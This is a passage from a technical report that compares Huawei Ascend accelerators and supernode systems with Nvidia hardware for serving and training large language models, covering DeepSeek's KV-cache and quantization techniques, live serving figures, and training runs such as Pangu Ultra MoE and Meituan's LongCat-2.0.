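| DeepSeek on H800, benchmark | 50.2 | 2,325 | 1.17 | 694 |
| SGLang software on H100 | 55.6 | 2,172 | 1.10 | 648 |

Per unit of bandwidth, the CloudMatrix is 13% behind DeepSeek's benchmark and 6% behind SGLang. It beats only DeepSeek's production average, which came from real users whose prompts and answers varied in length. Tokens per TFLOPS is still a reasonable measure for the expert layers, because large batches make them compute-bound. But Huawei also scores higher on this measure because its chips have less computing power, which does not benefit buyers.

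The Huawei result also assumes that the model guesses an extra token correctly 70% of the time, so each pass yields 1.7 tokens per user. At 50%, Huawei's speed would fall to about 1,710 tokens per second per chip. The SGLang result relies on the same 70% assumption.

The case for Huawei is stronger in prefill, where arithmetic matters most. The 910C processed 5,655 tokens per second per chip, compared with 6,288 for SGLang on an H100. That is 90% of the H100's speed with 76% of its peak arithmetic. The often-quoted figure of 6,688 for the 910C is for a case in which all experts are assumed to receive equal amounts of work. Switching the model from FP8 to INT8, which the 910C supports, did little harm to its accuracy. On 16 benchmarks, it scored at most 0.8 points below DeepSeek's own service.

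Faster answers cost a lot of throughput:

| Time limit per token (ms) | Users per chip | Measured time (ms) | Tokens/s per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 96 | 49.4 | 1,943 |
| 30 | 24 | 24.6 | 974 |
| 15 | 8 | 14.9 | 538 |

With eight users per chip, only about 70 tokens reach each expert copy in a pass. The chips then perform about 140 operations per byte in the expert layers, so memory bandwidth limits their speed again. The paper gives no Nvidia result at this speed.

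It does not compare the CloudMatrix with an NVL72 either. Epoch AI cites SemiAnalysis tests of a rack with the newer B300 GPUs. At about 35 tokens per second for each user, each GPU produced 1,920 or 9,228 tokens per second, depending on the software. The 910C produced 974 tokens per second at a similar speed per user, so a whole CloudMatrix would produce between 0.6 and 2.7 times as much as the rack. The comparison is rough, since the tests may differ in model, number format, text length and how they count tokens.

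Huawei has since improved its software. In *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025), its cloud division reports a peak of 2,400 tokens per second per chip at about 50 ms per token. That is 750 tokens per second for each TB/s of memory bandwidth, more than any of the Nvidia results in the table. Text length may explain part of the gain, because the earlier system reached 2,733 tokens per second per chip with shorter prompts. The cloud division also ran DeepSeek's models on all 768 dies of a CloudMatrix, using 288 for experts and 480 for attention. In production it usually aims for 35 ms per token, which requires smaller batches than the peak result did.

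### The Atlas 950 and UB-Mesh

Huawei's Atlas 950 uses a layered network, which Liao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in *UB-Mesh*. This design needs far fewer switches and optical cables than a non-blocking network for thousands of chips would. The eight chips on each board connect directly to one another. Each chip also connects to the chips in the same position on the rack's other seven boards, so it can reach any of the other 63 chips in the rack directly or through one intermediate chip.

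Sixteen racks form a pod of 1,024 chips. The racks are arranged as a four-by-four grid, and each connects directly to the others in its row and column. Large switches join eight pods into a system of 8,192 chips.

Each Ascend 950 can send 1 TB/s, but Epoch AI points out that this is the total it can put into the network, not a speed it can count on between any two chips. The UB-Mesh design shows how uneven the division can be. Each chip has 72 data lanes, of which 16 leave the rack by default. The 64 chips in a rack therefore have 1,024 outgoing lanes, and direct links to six other racks take up 768 of them. That leaves 256 for the switches between pods, or four per chip. If the Atlas 950 follows the same plan, its 1 TB/s divides like this:

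| Destination | Lanes per chip | Maximum speed per chip, one way (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Same rack | 56 | 778 |
| Other racks in the pod | 12 | 167 |
| Other pods | 4 | 56 |

A 910C in a CloudMatrix can send 392 GB/s to any part of its system. An Nvidia GPU can send 100 GB/s out of its NVL72 rack over a separate network. An Atlas 950 chip could be slower than either when sending data between pods. UB-Mesh can send data along several routes at once to get around a narrow link, but this helps only when other chips are not using those routes. Huawei has not published the speed between distant pairs of chips or between two halves of the system.

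The design relies on most traffic being local. For a mixture-of-experts model with 2 trillion weights, Liao and colleagues calculated that 97% of training traffic came from splitting individual layers and long texts among chips that usually sit close together. In their simulations, racks with direct links trained models at 93–96% of the speed of fully switched racks. Extending the direct links between racks slowed training by less than 1%. The network needed 98% fewer large switches and 93% fewer optical modules than a fully switched one. Huawei's engineers checked their simulator against prototype hardware but have not published measurements from a full-size system.

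Wide expert parallelism fits this design less well, because any token may need an expert on any chip. In the DeepSeek-R1 test, each 910C sent about 34 MB per layer in dispatch and combine together. This table shows how long the same traffic would take at different link speeds, ignoring other delays:

| Route | Speed (GB/s) | Time per layer (µs) | Time for 58 layers (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CloudMatrix 384 | 392 | 86 | 5 |
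| Atlas 950, all traffic leaving the rack | 222 | 152 | 9 |
| Atlas 950, all traffic between pods | 56 | 604 | 35 |

A decode pass in that test took about 84 ms, so an extra 4 ms would slow it only slightly, and software could overlap some of that delay with computation. An extra 30 ms would slow it seriously. Operators would therefore want to keep each copy of a model within one pod, and for this kind of work an Atlas 950 would behave more like eight systems of 1,024 chips than one of 8,192. Epoch AI is more optimistic about wide expert parallelism because the messages are small, so how quickly chips can send them may matter more than link bandwidth.

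### Systems in use

Huawei had deployed more than 300 of its 384-chip systems, also sold as the Atlas 900, at over 20 customers by September 2025, according to CGTN (2025). The total had passed 750 by the following summer (陶, 2026) and 1,000 by September 2026 (TechNode, 2026). A thousand full systems contain 384,000 Ascend 910Cs and about 3.1 million HBM stacks, nearly a quarter of China's stockpile of foreign HBM.

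The size of the Atlas 950 systems in use is less clear. Huawei first showed a working machine in public in July 2026. It had 1,024 chips in 16 racks, the size of one UB-Mesh pod. In September Huawei announced that Ascend 950 supernodes had entered commercial use. Its cloud division planned to offer Ascend 950 clusters in China from 30 September and abroad from 30 November, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026).

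These announcements do not give the number of chips per customer. Huawei lets buyers expand an Atlas 950 in steps of 64 chips, and the related Atlas 850E starts at eight, according to Techzine's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperPoD for AI infrastructure*. An "Ascend 950 supernode" could therefore be much smaller than the 8,192-chip version. Huawei planned to launch that version in the fourth quarter of 2026, and no customer is publicly known to be running it.

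The full version would have 128 racks of accelerators and cover 1,000 square metres, according to Digital Watch's *Huawei unveils roadmap for next-generation AI super pods*. Converge Digest lists its FP8 speed as 8 exaFLOPS (EFLOPS), or 8 million TFLOPS. That is about 6.5 times the speed of a Rubin NVL72, with 114 times as many chips.

In 2025 Huawei also announced an Atlas 960 for late 2027, with 15,488 chips and 30 EFLOPS. In September 2026 it launched a smaller version, the Atlas 960E, with up to 4,096 chips, 8 EFLOPS and about 1,000 TB of HBM. At eight stacks per chip, a full system would need almost 33,000 HBM stacks of a type CXMT has not yet shown it can make in volume.

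Huawei's plans for even larger clusters also depend on chip supply. The Atlas 950 SuperCluster would join 64 full-size SuperPoDs over a slower network. It would need 524,000 chips, about half of the Ascend 950s that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

### Power, failures and the case for size

The optical links that connect so many chips can use a lot of power, as the Atlas 960E shows. Conventional optical modules plug into the edge of a circuit board, whereas the 960E has optical engines close to its chips. According to newswit's *Huawei Launches the World's First NPO-based SuperPoD* (2026), a copy of Huawei's press release, 5,500 engines replace 48,000 modules and save more than 550 kW. TechNode gives the number of modules as 40,000. The saving is about 134 W per accelerator, so a conventional design of this size would have used at least that much power on optics for each chip.

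Optical parts also fail more often than copper cables. Liao and colleagues estimated that the network of a fully switched 8,192-chip system would fail every 13.8 hours on average, mostly because of its optics, and that UB-Mesh would extend the average time between failures to 98.5 hours. Each rack also has a spare accelerator that can take over from a broken one.

Those figures leave out chip failures. 陶 notes that Meta's training of Llama 3.1 on about 16,000 GPUs stopped 419 times in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, a job on 8,192 chips would stop about four times a day. Assembly is also difficult at this scale. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had manufacturing problems with a rack of just 72 GPUs.

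Uneven links also make the software harder to write. A program can treat all 72 GPUs in an NVL72 alike, but on an Atlas 950 it has to put the parts of a model that communicate most on neighbouring chips and adjust when a chip fails. Communication delay also limits how finely engineers can divide a model. Tao (陶) gives a round trip of 3 microseconds for the Atlas 950, while Nvidia's researchers calculated that chips sharing a model must synchronize within about 1 microsecond.

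Huawei argues that communication limits large AI systems more than the speed of each chip does. At the launch of the Atlas 950, Huawei (2025) called links between chips "a major bottleneck" and presented its experience with networks as the answer. Its cloud division found that the communication steps, dispatch and combine, took at least 25% of the time spent on mixture-of-experts layers, even on a CloudMatrix. The share appears to be higher on ordinary clusters. SGLang's developers reported that overlapping communication with calculation sped up decode by 35% on H100s. The gain was only 6–9% on the CloudMatrix, where there was less communication delay to hide.

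This is good evidence that a supernode beats a cluster of eight-GPU servers for such models, but not that links matter more than chips. If communication takes 25% of the time, removing it would make those layers 1.33 times as fast, while doubling chip speed would make them 1.6 times as fast. Nvidia's racks offer both faster chips and faster links.

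## Serving DeepSeek models on Ascend chips

Chinese AI companies also cope with scarce memory by designing models that need less of it. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, published in September 2026, stores 890 bytes for each token of a conversation, compared with about 164,000 for Llama 3-70B. In December, DeepSeek announced that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for the model. Other teams have had more trouble running DeepSeek models on Ascend, mainly because of Huawei's software.

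### How DeepSeek shrank the KV cache

In ordinary attention, every attention head stores its own key and value for every token. If Llama 3-70B worked this way, its 64 heads would need 2 × 128 × 64 × 80 numbers per token, or 1.3 MB at one byte each. The real model shares each key and value among eight heads, which reduces this to 164 KB.

DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention (MLA) stores one short list of numbers per token in each layer, and every head derives its keys and values from that list. DeepSeek-R1 stores 576 numbers per token in each of its 61 layers, or 70 KB per token at two bytes per number. Ordinary attention with 128 heads would need 57 times as much memory.

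| Model | Bits per number | Cache per token | Cache for 32,768 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3-70B with ordinary attention | 8 | 1.3 MB | 43 GB |
| Llama 3-70B as built | 8 | 164 KB | 5.4 GB |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16 | 70 KB | 2.3 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | mostly 8 | about 3.6 KB | 0.12 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 4 | 890 bytes | 0.03 GB |

The design details in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) account for the last figure:

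cache per token = (3 × ½ + 1) entries × (256 + 32 + 68) bytes = 890 bytes

Of the model's 40 layers, 38 use this long-range cache. Only four create entries, and the others reuse them. Three of the four merge every two tokens into one entry and the fourth creates one entry per token, so the model stores 2.5 entries per token. Each entry has 512 four-bit numbers (256 bytes), their scale factors (32 bytes) and a search key (68 bytes). Every layer also keeps a more precise record of only the last 128 tokens, so it doesn't grow with the conversation.

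One gigabyte of HBM can therefore hold the cache for 34 conversations of 32,768 tokens, but less than a fifth of the cache for one such conversation with Llama 3-70B. DeepSeek reports that the four-bit cache reduced quality only slightly.

### Reading only part of the cache

Sharing cache entries between layers saves memory capacity, but each layer still has to read them. In a conversation of 100,000 tokens, V4.1-Flash's layers would together read about 835 MB for each new token if they used the whole cache.

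Sparse attention avoids most of this reading. A small component called an indexer compares the new token with the short search keys and picks the 512 most relevant entries, and attention reads only those. Most layers reuse another layer's selection. The model then reads about 30 MB per token, calculated from the published design, and more than half of that is search keys. For 100 such users on one Ascend 950DT, reading the caches would take about 0.7 ms per step instead of 21 ms.

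The search still takes longer as the context grows, because a few layers check every key. But the total arithmetic for each new token rises by only a quarter between 4,000 and 1 million tokens.

V4.1-Flash also needs less arithmetic for prefill. Most of the prompt goes through only the first 20 layers, which produce the long-range cache for the other 20 as well. The model uses 8 billion weights per token in prefill and 16 billion in decode. That suits the Ascend 950, which has only half the H100's arithmetic speed.

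### Smaller weights

Storing weights in fewer bits can save both memory capacity and bandwidth. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the predecessor of V4.1-Flash, has 284 billion weights, which take up 568 GB at 16 bits each. This exceeds the 512 GB of memory in a server with eight 64 GB Ascend 910Bs. The model fits at eight bits per weight, and *DeepSeek V4 Flash*, a guide from the developers of the widely used open-source inference program vLLM, recommends such a server for the INT8 version.

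*DeepSeek-V4-Flash (W8A8)*, by the Chinese cloud software company Alauda, lists the INT8 version of the model at about 280 GB. A version with mostly four-bit weights takes up 151 GB, and Alauda's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash (W4A8)* describes running it on eight older Ascend cards with only 32 GB each.

Smaller weights speed up decode only if they reduce HBM traffic. The software may have to convert them back to 16 bits for the arithmetic units, ideally on the chip itself. If it writes the converted weights to HBM and then reads them again, each eight-bit weight causes five bytes of traffic, compared with two for an ordinary 16-bit weight.

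Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *A-IO*, found that storing a model's weights in 8 bits instead of 16 did not speed it up on an Ascend 910B. A model with 7 billion weights produced 16.9 tokens per second at 8 bits and 17.2 at 16 bits. They concluded that this kind of quantization saves storage but not bandwidth, because the chip converts the weights to 16 bits before multiplying.

Zhang and colleagues deliberately used a standard research library instead of an optimized inference engine, so their test is weak evidence of what the hardware can do. Reading 14 GB of weights 17 times per second uses about 240 GB/s, only 15% of the 910B's memory bandwidth. A model one-seventh the size was only a quarter faster. Software delays must have limited both models far more than memory did, so halving the memory traffic would have made little difference.

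Lossless compression shrinks weights without changing their values. *ENEC* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a project of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Huawei, compresses 16-bit weights by exploiting their predictable bits. The eight exponent bits, which set a number's rough size, carry only about 2.6 bits of information. The other eight bits are almost random, so the best possible result is about 10.6 bits per weight, a saving of about a third.

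Compressing weights with ENEC made inference up to 6.3 times as fast when the chip would otherwise have fetched them from the server's ordinary memory. The gain is probably this large because compression lets some models fit in HBM, since a one-third reduction in size can't explain it alone. Qwen3-32B, one of the test models, needs about 66 GB at 16 bits, slightly more than a 910B has, but could shrink to about 43 GB.

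ENEC would slow decoding for a model that already fits in memory. It decompresses at most 336 GB/s, so 66 GB of weights would take about 200 ms to decompress on each pass, while HBM could deliver them uncompressed in 41 ms. ENEC would also do little to shrink DeepSeek's recent models, because their eight-bit and four-bit weights have few predictable bits left to compress.

### Several tokens per pass

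Multi-token prediction reduces how often the chip reads the weights. A small add-on guesses the next few tokens, and the main model checks all the guesses in one pass. It keeps the correct ones up to the first mistake and adds one token of its own. If each guess is right with probability p, the average yield from n guesses is:

tokens per pass = 1 + p + p² + … + pⁿ

At 70% accuracy, guessing one extra token per pass produces 1.7 tokens on average and cuts the weight data read per token by 41%. Guessing five, the maximum in V4.1-Flash, produces 2.9 tokens and cuts the data read per token by 66%.

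The chip does arithmetic even for guesses that turn out to be wrong. Checking five guesses means processing six positions for an average of 2.9 usable tokens, about twice the arithmetic per token of generating one token at a time. In a mixture-of-experts model, the chip may also have to read additional experts for the extra positions. V4.1-Flash therefore estimates how reliable its guesses are and checks fewer of them when the system is busy.

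The method also needs good software. When Zhang and colleagues used a separate small model to make the guesses on a 910B, speed fell from 17 to 4 tokens per second. They blamed delays in switching between the two models.

### Moving data out of HBM

Ordinary server memory and solid-state drives (SSDs) are much slower than HBM, but cheaper and easier for Chinese companies to buy. Huawei's Unified Cache Manager, announced in August 2025, spreads KV cache data across HBM, ordinary memory and SSDs according to how often the model uses it.

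Slow storage works well for data that the model reads once per request, as does the CloudMatrix's memory pool. DeepSeek keeps each conversation's long-range cache on SSDs for at least 72 hours. For 100,000 tokens, V4.1-Flash's long-range cache takes up 89 MB. A fast SSD reading at 7 GB/s could load it in 13 ms, while Llama 3-70B's cache for the same text would take 2.3 seconds to read.

DeepSeek keeps the detailed record of the last 128 tokens in ordinary memory for a few minutes, rather than storing it on SSDs. If a user returns later, DeepSeek approximates the record by processing those 128 tokens again. It found that this barely affected the answers.

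Data can also be kept in slower memory if the system can determine early enough which parts it will need. V4.1-Flash has a lookup memory called Engram with 196 billion weights, in addition to the 552 billion in the main model. Engram stores information about sequences of two to four tokens. The tokens alone determine which entries the model needs, so the system can fetch those entries from ordinary memory while the first layer is still running. Each token needs only about 12 KB from Engram, and keeping Engram outside HBM saves 196 GB of HBM, slightly more than the total on two 96 GB Ascend 950DTs.

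Reading a KV cache from slow storage during decode is much harder, because attention needs it for every new token. The table shows how long it takes to read the whole cache, and 0.2% of it, for a Llama 3-70B conversation of 32,768 tokens.

| Location of the cache | Speed (GB/s) | Whole cache, 5.4 GB | 0.2% of the cache, 11 MB |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM of an Ascend 950DT | 4,000 | 1.3 ms | 0.003 ms |
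| Memory pool of a CloudMatrix 384 | 392 | 14 ms | 0.03 ms |
| One fast SSD | 7 | 767 ms | 1.5 ms |

With ordinary attention, an SSD would limit the user to little more than one token per second, but sparse attention makes the delay manageable. The Chinese company MiniMax built its M4 model, released in December 2026, around this idea. Chi and Xu (2026) report in *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* that only about 0.2% of the data enters M4's attention calculations.

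M4's sparse attention selects, two layers in advance, the parts of the cache that a layer will need. Its storage software, MFlashKV, then fetches them from SSDs while the model keeps computing. *MiniMax 开源 MFlashKV* (杨, 2026) reports that M4 generated each token as fast in MiniMax's tests as with the whole cache in HBM, and that Chinese SSDs cut the cost of storing the cache by about 99.4%.

Decode can still stall if too many users share a drive. MiniMax reports 1,589 tokens per second on each Ascend 950DT at 100 tokens per second per user, so each chip serves about 16 users. If each user needed 11 MB per token, one SSD would take 25 ms to supply the data for each step, but the target speed allows only 10 ms. The system would need at least three drives per chip or have to keep the most frequently used data in HBM.

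SSDs don't remove the need for HBM either. M4 has 2.74 trillion weights, and even at half a byte each they would fill the memory of more than fourteen 96 GB 950DTs.

### DeepSeek's live service

On 1 December 2026, DeepSeek released the Ascend version of DeepInfer, the software it uses to serve V4.1-Flash, and published figures from two hours of live operation. The most complete account is 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026).

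| Measure on the Ascend 950DT | Result |
|---|---|
| Average input | 98,440 tokens |
| Share of input already in the cache | 97.2% |
| Median wait for the first token | 277 ms |
| Speed for each user | 137.9 tokens per second |
| New input processed per card | 26,030 tokens per second |
| Revenue per card at off-peak prices | 117.9 yuan per hour |

The wait was short largely because the cache rate was high. On average, only about 2,760 tokens of each request were new, which one card could process in 0.11 seconds. Processing all 98,440 tokens would have taken 3.8 seconds. Users who send long new documents would therefore wait longer.

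DeepSeek's software uses the chip fairly well during prefill. Each new token needs about 16 billion operations, not counting attention, so 26,030 tokens per second correspond to 416 TFLOPS, or 42% of the 950DT's FP8 peak. If much of the work ran in FP4, the share of the available peak would be lower.

DeepSeek described the speed and economics as among the best in the world, according to 钛媒体's *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码*. But 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾平台生产级推理代码DeepInfer 已承接V4.1 Flash流量* (2026) calculates that a 950DT earns only about a third as much per hour as a leading chip, which it takes to be an Nvidia Blackwell GPU. That ratio is plausible, since the 950DT has half the B300's memory bandwidth and about 15% of its FP4 speed. At 117.9 yuan per hour, a fully used 950DT would earn back its September price of 250,000 yuan in about three months, before electricity and other costs.

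TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that the released code includes improvements to calculation, communication, memory management and scheduling. DeepSeek had already released Ascend versions of its main kernels, the small programs that run on the chip, on 30 September. Other companies can now inspect and reuse this work, but they can't confirm the traffic figures from the code. Two hours is also too short to show how reliable the service is over weeks.

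### A field study on 16 Ascend devices

A much smaller team had a harder time. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) describes running two versions of DeepSeek-V4-Flash on one server with 16 Ascend 910 devices. Each device had 64 GB of memory, as much as a 910B or half of a 910C. Yu, a researcher at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, used vLLM-Ascend, the plug-in that connects vLLM to Huawei's chips.

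The first version, in INT8, graded 20 other language models' answers to questions about values and safety. The second combined DeepSeek's model with an image-recognition component from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and took up about 540 GB at 16-bit precision.

Yu had to make 12 changes to the plug-in's source code before both versions worked. One fault made the image model crash on its first real request, although it had started normally. Another corrupted the output without any error message, but only when the model's layers were split between two groups of chips.

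Yu also gave up speed to get correct or stable results. The image model ran without two features that speed up communication between chips, and without graph capture, which saves time by preparing a sequence of operations in advance. The safest setup for the grading model left out multi-token prediction.

Even then, the chips sometimes failed under sustained load with memory-address errors that Yu could not trace. A separate program checked the service every 30 seconds and restarted it when necessary. Total throughput peaked at about four parallel streams of requests and fell sharply at six, when dozens of requests were waiting.

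Both versions worked. After the changes, the image model scored 57.8% on MMMU, a test of questions about images, and 48.0% on the harder MMMU-Pro, matching or exceeding the original software's scores. Yu concluded that the hardware was capable, but that most of the cost of using it would come from engineering work rather than the chips.

A test by one team on one machine can show that such faults exist and that skilled users can work around them, but not how common they are. Yu chose two models that use some of the newest and least tested features, and the image model was an unusual combination, so a simpler model might have caused far less trouble. Yu also didn't run the same work on Nvidia chips, where some problems might have appeared too. AMD's software performed poorly when DeepSeek-V4 came out, according to SemiAnalysis, but became more than 100 times as fast within 26 days.

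The study shows that official support can mean less than it seems to. Zhang (2026) reported in *DeepSeek-V4 Officially Released and Open-Sourced* "full compatibility" with Huawei's Ascend 950 and A3 systems on the day of the model's release in April. Yu's paper appeared in July. DeepSeek's later results came from newer chips and from engineers who could write their own kernels and scheduling software, which most Ascend users can't do.

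### CANN and CUDA

Much of this difficulty comes from CANN, Huawei's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA. CANN dates from 2018, and Epoch AI considers it years behind CUDA. Leading AI companies have pushed Nvidia's chips to their limits for years, and Nvidia has used what they found to improve its software and its next chips. Chinese companies could now do the same for Huawei, but they still choose Nvidia hardware when they can get it.

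On Nvidia chips, a compiler can generate a missing kernel while the program runs. The Ascend setup in Yu's study had no such compiler, so unusual operations fell back to a slower mode. Many features worked alone but failed when combined, because nobody had tested them together.

Some limits come from the hardware. Yang and colleagues found that ordinary compression programs run very slowly on the 910B because its vector units can't easily make separate decisions for each number or write results to scattered places in memory. GPUs handle such irregular work much better.

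In response, Huawei announced in August 2025 that it would open-source CANN, which lets outside developers repair and extend it. Huawei also supports vLLM, so that companies can keep using a familiar program when they change chips. Huawei engineer Hu Ting, quoted by Chi and Xu, compared the plug-in mechanism to a universal socket and promised "ready-to-use" performance. Yu's 12 changes show that the connection did not always work that smoothly.

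The Ascend 950's GPU-style programming model addresses the hardware limits more directly by letting programmers write irregular operations much as they would for an Nvidia GPU. This doesn't help owners of the 910B and 910C, and developers still have to write and test kernels that use the new programming model.

### The same savings on Nvidia chips

Most of these techniques work on Nvidia hardware too. DeepInfer supported both Nvidia and Huawei chips from its first release in October, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026). V4.1-Flash converts its four-bit cache before attention uses it, so that chips don't need built-in support for the four-bit format.

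This makes comparisons between different models misleading. *MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei’s Ascend 950DT matches rivals* (Downing, 2026) reports MiniMax's claim that M4 on a 950DT produces as many tokens per chip as competing models on Nvidia's GB300. Xinhua Daily Telegraph puts M4's throughput at three times that of Kimi K3.1 on the GB300. Both results mix the chip's effect with the model's, and M4 might be much faster on a GB300 as well.

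Reducing memory traffic could widen Nvidia's per-chip lead. As a model reads less data for each calculation, arithmetic speed becomes the bottleneck, and that is where Huawei's chips are weakest. But Chinese companies may gain more from using less HBM, because their HBM supply limits how many of these chips they can build.

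## Training large models on Chinese chips

Developers use Chinese chips more often to serve models than to train them, but Huawei, the food-delivery company Meituan and the state-owned carrier China Telecom have each pretrained a large mixture-of-experts model from scratch on them. The largest is Meituan's LongCat-2.0, with 1.6 trillion weights. Its pretraining took about 10²⁵ operations, roughly a fiftieth of the estimate for Grok 4, a 2025 model from the American company xAI. Other teams have used Chinese chips only for post-training, which adapts a pretrained model to particular tasks and needs much less data.

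### Why training is harder than serving

In training, thousands of chips work on one model for weeks and combine their results at every step, so the slowest chip limits the speed of the whole job and one failure can stop it. Serving a model is less vulnerable because a company usually runs many copies, and if one fails, the others keep handling requests. At the failure rate of Meta's Llama 3.1 run, a training job on 50,000 chips would stop about once an hour. If restarting and repeating lost work took 15 minutes each time, the cluster would lose about a quarter of its time.

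A numerical error also does more damage in training, where it changes the weights that every later step builds on, than in serving, where it may spoil one answer. Faulty chips sometimes return wrong numbers without any error message. Repeating the calculation doesn't always expose the fault, because rounding can make even correct runs differ slightly when the same numbers are added in a different order. Deterministic computation fixes the order, so two correct runs of the same step match bit for bit. Meituan used it for an earlier model to make experiments reproducible and to detect this silent corruption, according to the company's *LongCat-Flash-Chat*.

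Exchanging gradients takes time too. Engineers measure the combined effect of these problems with model FLOPs utilization (MFU), the share of the chips' peak arithmetic that a run turns into useful work. Waiting for data and recomputing activations to save memory both lower MFU.

### Pangu Ultra MoE and DeepSeek's R2

*Pangu Ultra MoE* (May 2025), by Huawei's own model team, describes a model with 718 billion weights, 39 billion of which are used for each token. The team reported training it on about 6,000 Ascend chips at 1.46 million tokens per second. Model FLOPs utilization (MFU), the share of the chips' peak computing speed used for the model's calculations, was 30.0%.

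To fit the model to the Ascend 910B before training, Huawei's engineers simulated about 10,000 designs on the chip and picked one with 61 layers and 256 experts per layer, the same numbers as in DeepSeek-R1. They preferred matrix dimensions that are multiples of 256 because the chip's matrix unit multiplies 16-by-16 blocks, and such matrices divide evenly into these blocks even after being split among chips. The simulated time per training step was within about 10% of the real time.

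The first setup, on about 4,000 chips, had reached an MFU of only 18.9%. The gains in this table are cumulative, and the three middle MFU values are calculated from them.

| Change | Total gain | MFU |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | – | 18.9% |
| Recomputing or moving only selected activations | 15.8% | 21.9% |
| Overlapping communication with calculation | 28.6% | 24.3% |
| Sending tasks to the chips more efficiently | 49.2% | 28.2% |
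| Merging small operations | 58.7% | 30.0% |

To save memory, the engineers recomputed the activations that took little computation and moved some others to the servers' ordinary memory. They also sent tokens to the right experts in two stages, first between servers and then over the faster links inside each server. About 95% of communication took place while the chips were calculating.

One of the two largest gains came from keeping the accelerators supplied with work. Each server's general-purpose processors have to send the accelerators a constant stream of small tasks, and the processors often fell behind. Huawei removed points where the processors and accelerators had to wait for each other, and it reserved processor cores for sending tasks. A separate program moved busy experts to less busy chips during the run, which raised MFU by a tenth.

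DeepSeek, by contrast, reportedly failed to train R2, its planned successor to R1, on Ascend chips. In August 2025 the *Financial Times*, citing people familiar with the matter, wrote that Chinese authorities had encouraged the company to use the chips, but it ran into persistent technical problems. Huawei sent engineers to DeepSeek's office, and they still could not complete a successful training run. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Ascend for inference. The newspaper gave the failed attempt as the main reason R2 missed its planned May launch. Industry insiders complained of unstable chips, slow links between chips and poor software.

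The two reports are compatible. Huawei controlled both the chips and the software, and could choose a model that suited them. DeepSeek was trying to move its own methods to CANN, Huawei's less mature software layer. The account of R2 relies on anonymous sources and gives few technical details, so it can't establish which problem was decisive. But it is consistent with DeepSeek's later choices. *Meituan debuts China's biggest AI model trained on local chips* (Shen, 2026) reports that in April 2026 DeepSeek still used Chinese chips only for inference with V4-Pro.

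### Post-training DeepSeek-V4-Pro

Others have since post-trained V4-Pro on Ascend. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, describes updating all 1.6 trillion weights on Ascend 910Cs in CloudMatrix 384 systems. The institute worked with Huawei and used at least 1,000 of the chips, a Shenzhen government figure reported in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*.

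Updating every weight takes a lot of memory even if the dataset is small. At the usual 16 bytes per weight, the model, its gradients and the optimizer state take up 25.6 TB, not counting activations. That is the full memory of 200 Ascend 910Cs.

The team started from publicly available training code, which reached an MFU of 11.67%, and raised it to 34.22%. It profiled the work and found that communication took up 52% of the time the chips spent running programs.

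| Type of communication | Share of communication time |
|---|---|
| Combining results and gradients between chips | 48.4% |
| Passing data between groups of layers | 36.7% |
| Sending tokens to experts and back | 14.5% |
| Other | 0.4% |

Expert traffic, a problem on many clusters, was a small part of the total because the supernode's links are fast. DeepSeek's sparse attention was a bigger problem. It reduces arithmetic but still took about a quarter of the calculation time, because the chip had to collect small pieces of data scattered across memory. The vector units were busy for only 9.5% of that time, while the matrix units were busy for more than 90% of the time spent on ordinary matrix multiplications. The team used an AI agent to help rewrite the slowest kernels.

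The post-training improved both models at operations research, the mathematics of problems such as scheduling and delivery routes. V4-Pro's average score on such tests rose from 70.2% to 77.3%, and the smaller V4-Flash's rose from 60.5% to 71.8%, ahead of GPT-5.4-Mini at 67.8%. The last stage of training used only about 10,000 examples. Most of V4-Pro's abilities came from DeepSeek's original pretraining, which did not use Chinese chips. The results are therefore evidence about Ascend's ability to run a complicated training program, but little evidence about its ability to handle months of pretraining.

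### LongCat-2.0

Meituan had already released a model on 30 June 2026 that was trained on Chinese hardware at a much larger scale. Its model card, *LongCat-2.0*, lists 1.6 trillion weights, about 48 billion of them active per token, and pretraining on more than 35 trillion tokens. Meituan reports that training never failed in a way it could fix only by returning to an earlier version of the weights.

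The run used more than 50,000 Chinese-made accelerators, according to The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia*. It took more than a month, according to Tabbit's *LongCat-2.0 Official Technical Blog* (2026), a summary of Meituan's technical post. These figures fit the steady speed of more than 1 trillion tokens per day that 杨 (2026) reports in *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布*. At 1 trillion tokens per day, 35 trillion tokens would take 35 days.

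Meituan doesn't name the chip. Its model card refers only to "AI ASIC superpods", and an ASIC is any chip designed for one kind of work. But Shen points out that Meituan wrote on WeChat that it had used the Huawei Collective Communication Library, which manages communication between Huawei's chips. Huawei is therefore the likely supplier. According to xyzlabs in *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs*, the often-repeated claim that Meituan used 50,000 Ascend 910Cs is an inference that neither company has confirmed.

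Other details also suggest that the chips are Ascend 910Cs, but they cast doubt on the count of 50,000. Meituan's superpods have up to 48 machines, the same as a CloudMatrix 384. Each accelerator has about 60 GB of usable memory, according to BestHub's *Beyond DeepSeek V4*. That is close to the 64 GB of a single 910C die, so Meituan may have counted each of the 910C's two dies as an accelerator. If so, 50,000 accelerators would be 25,000 Ascend 910Cs.

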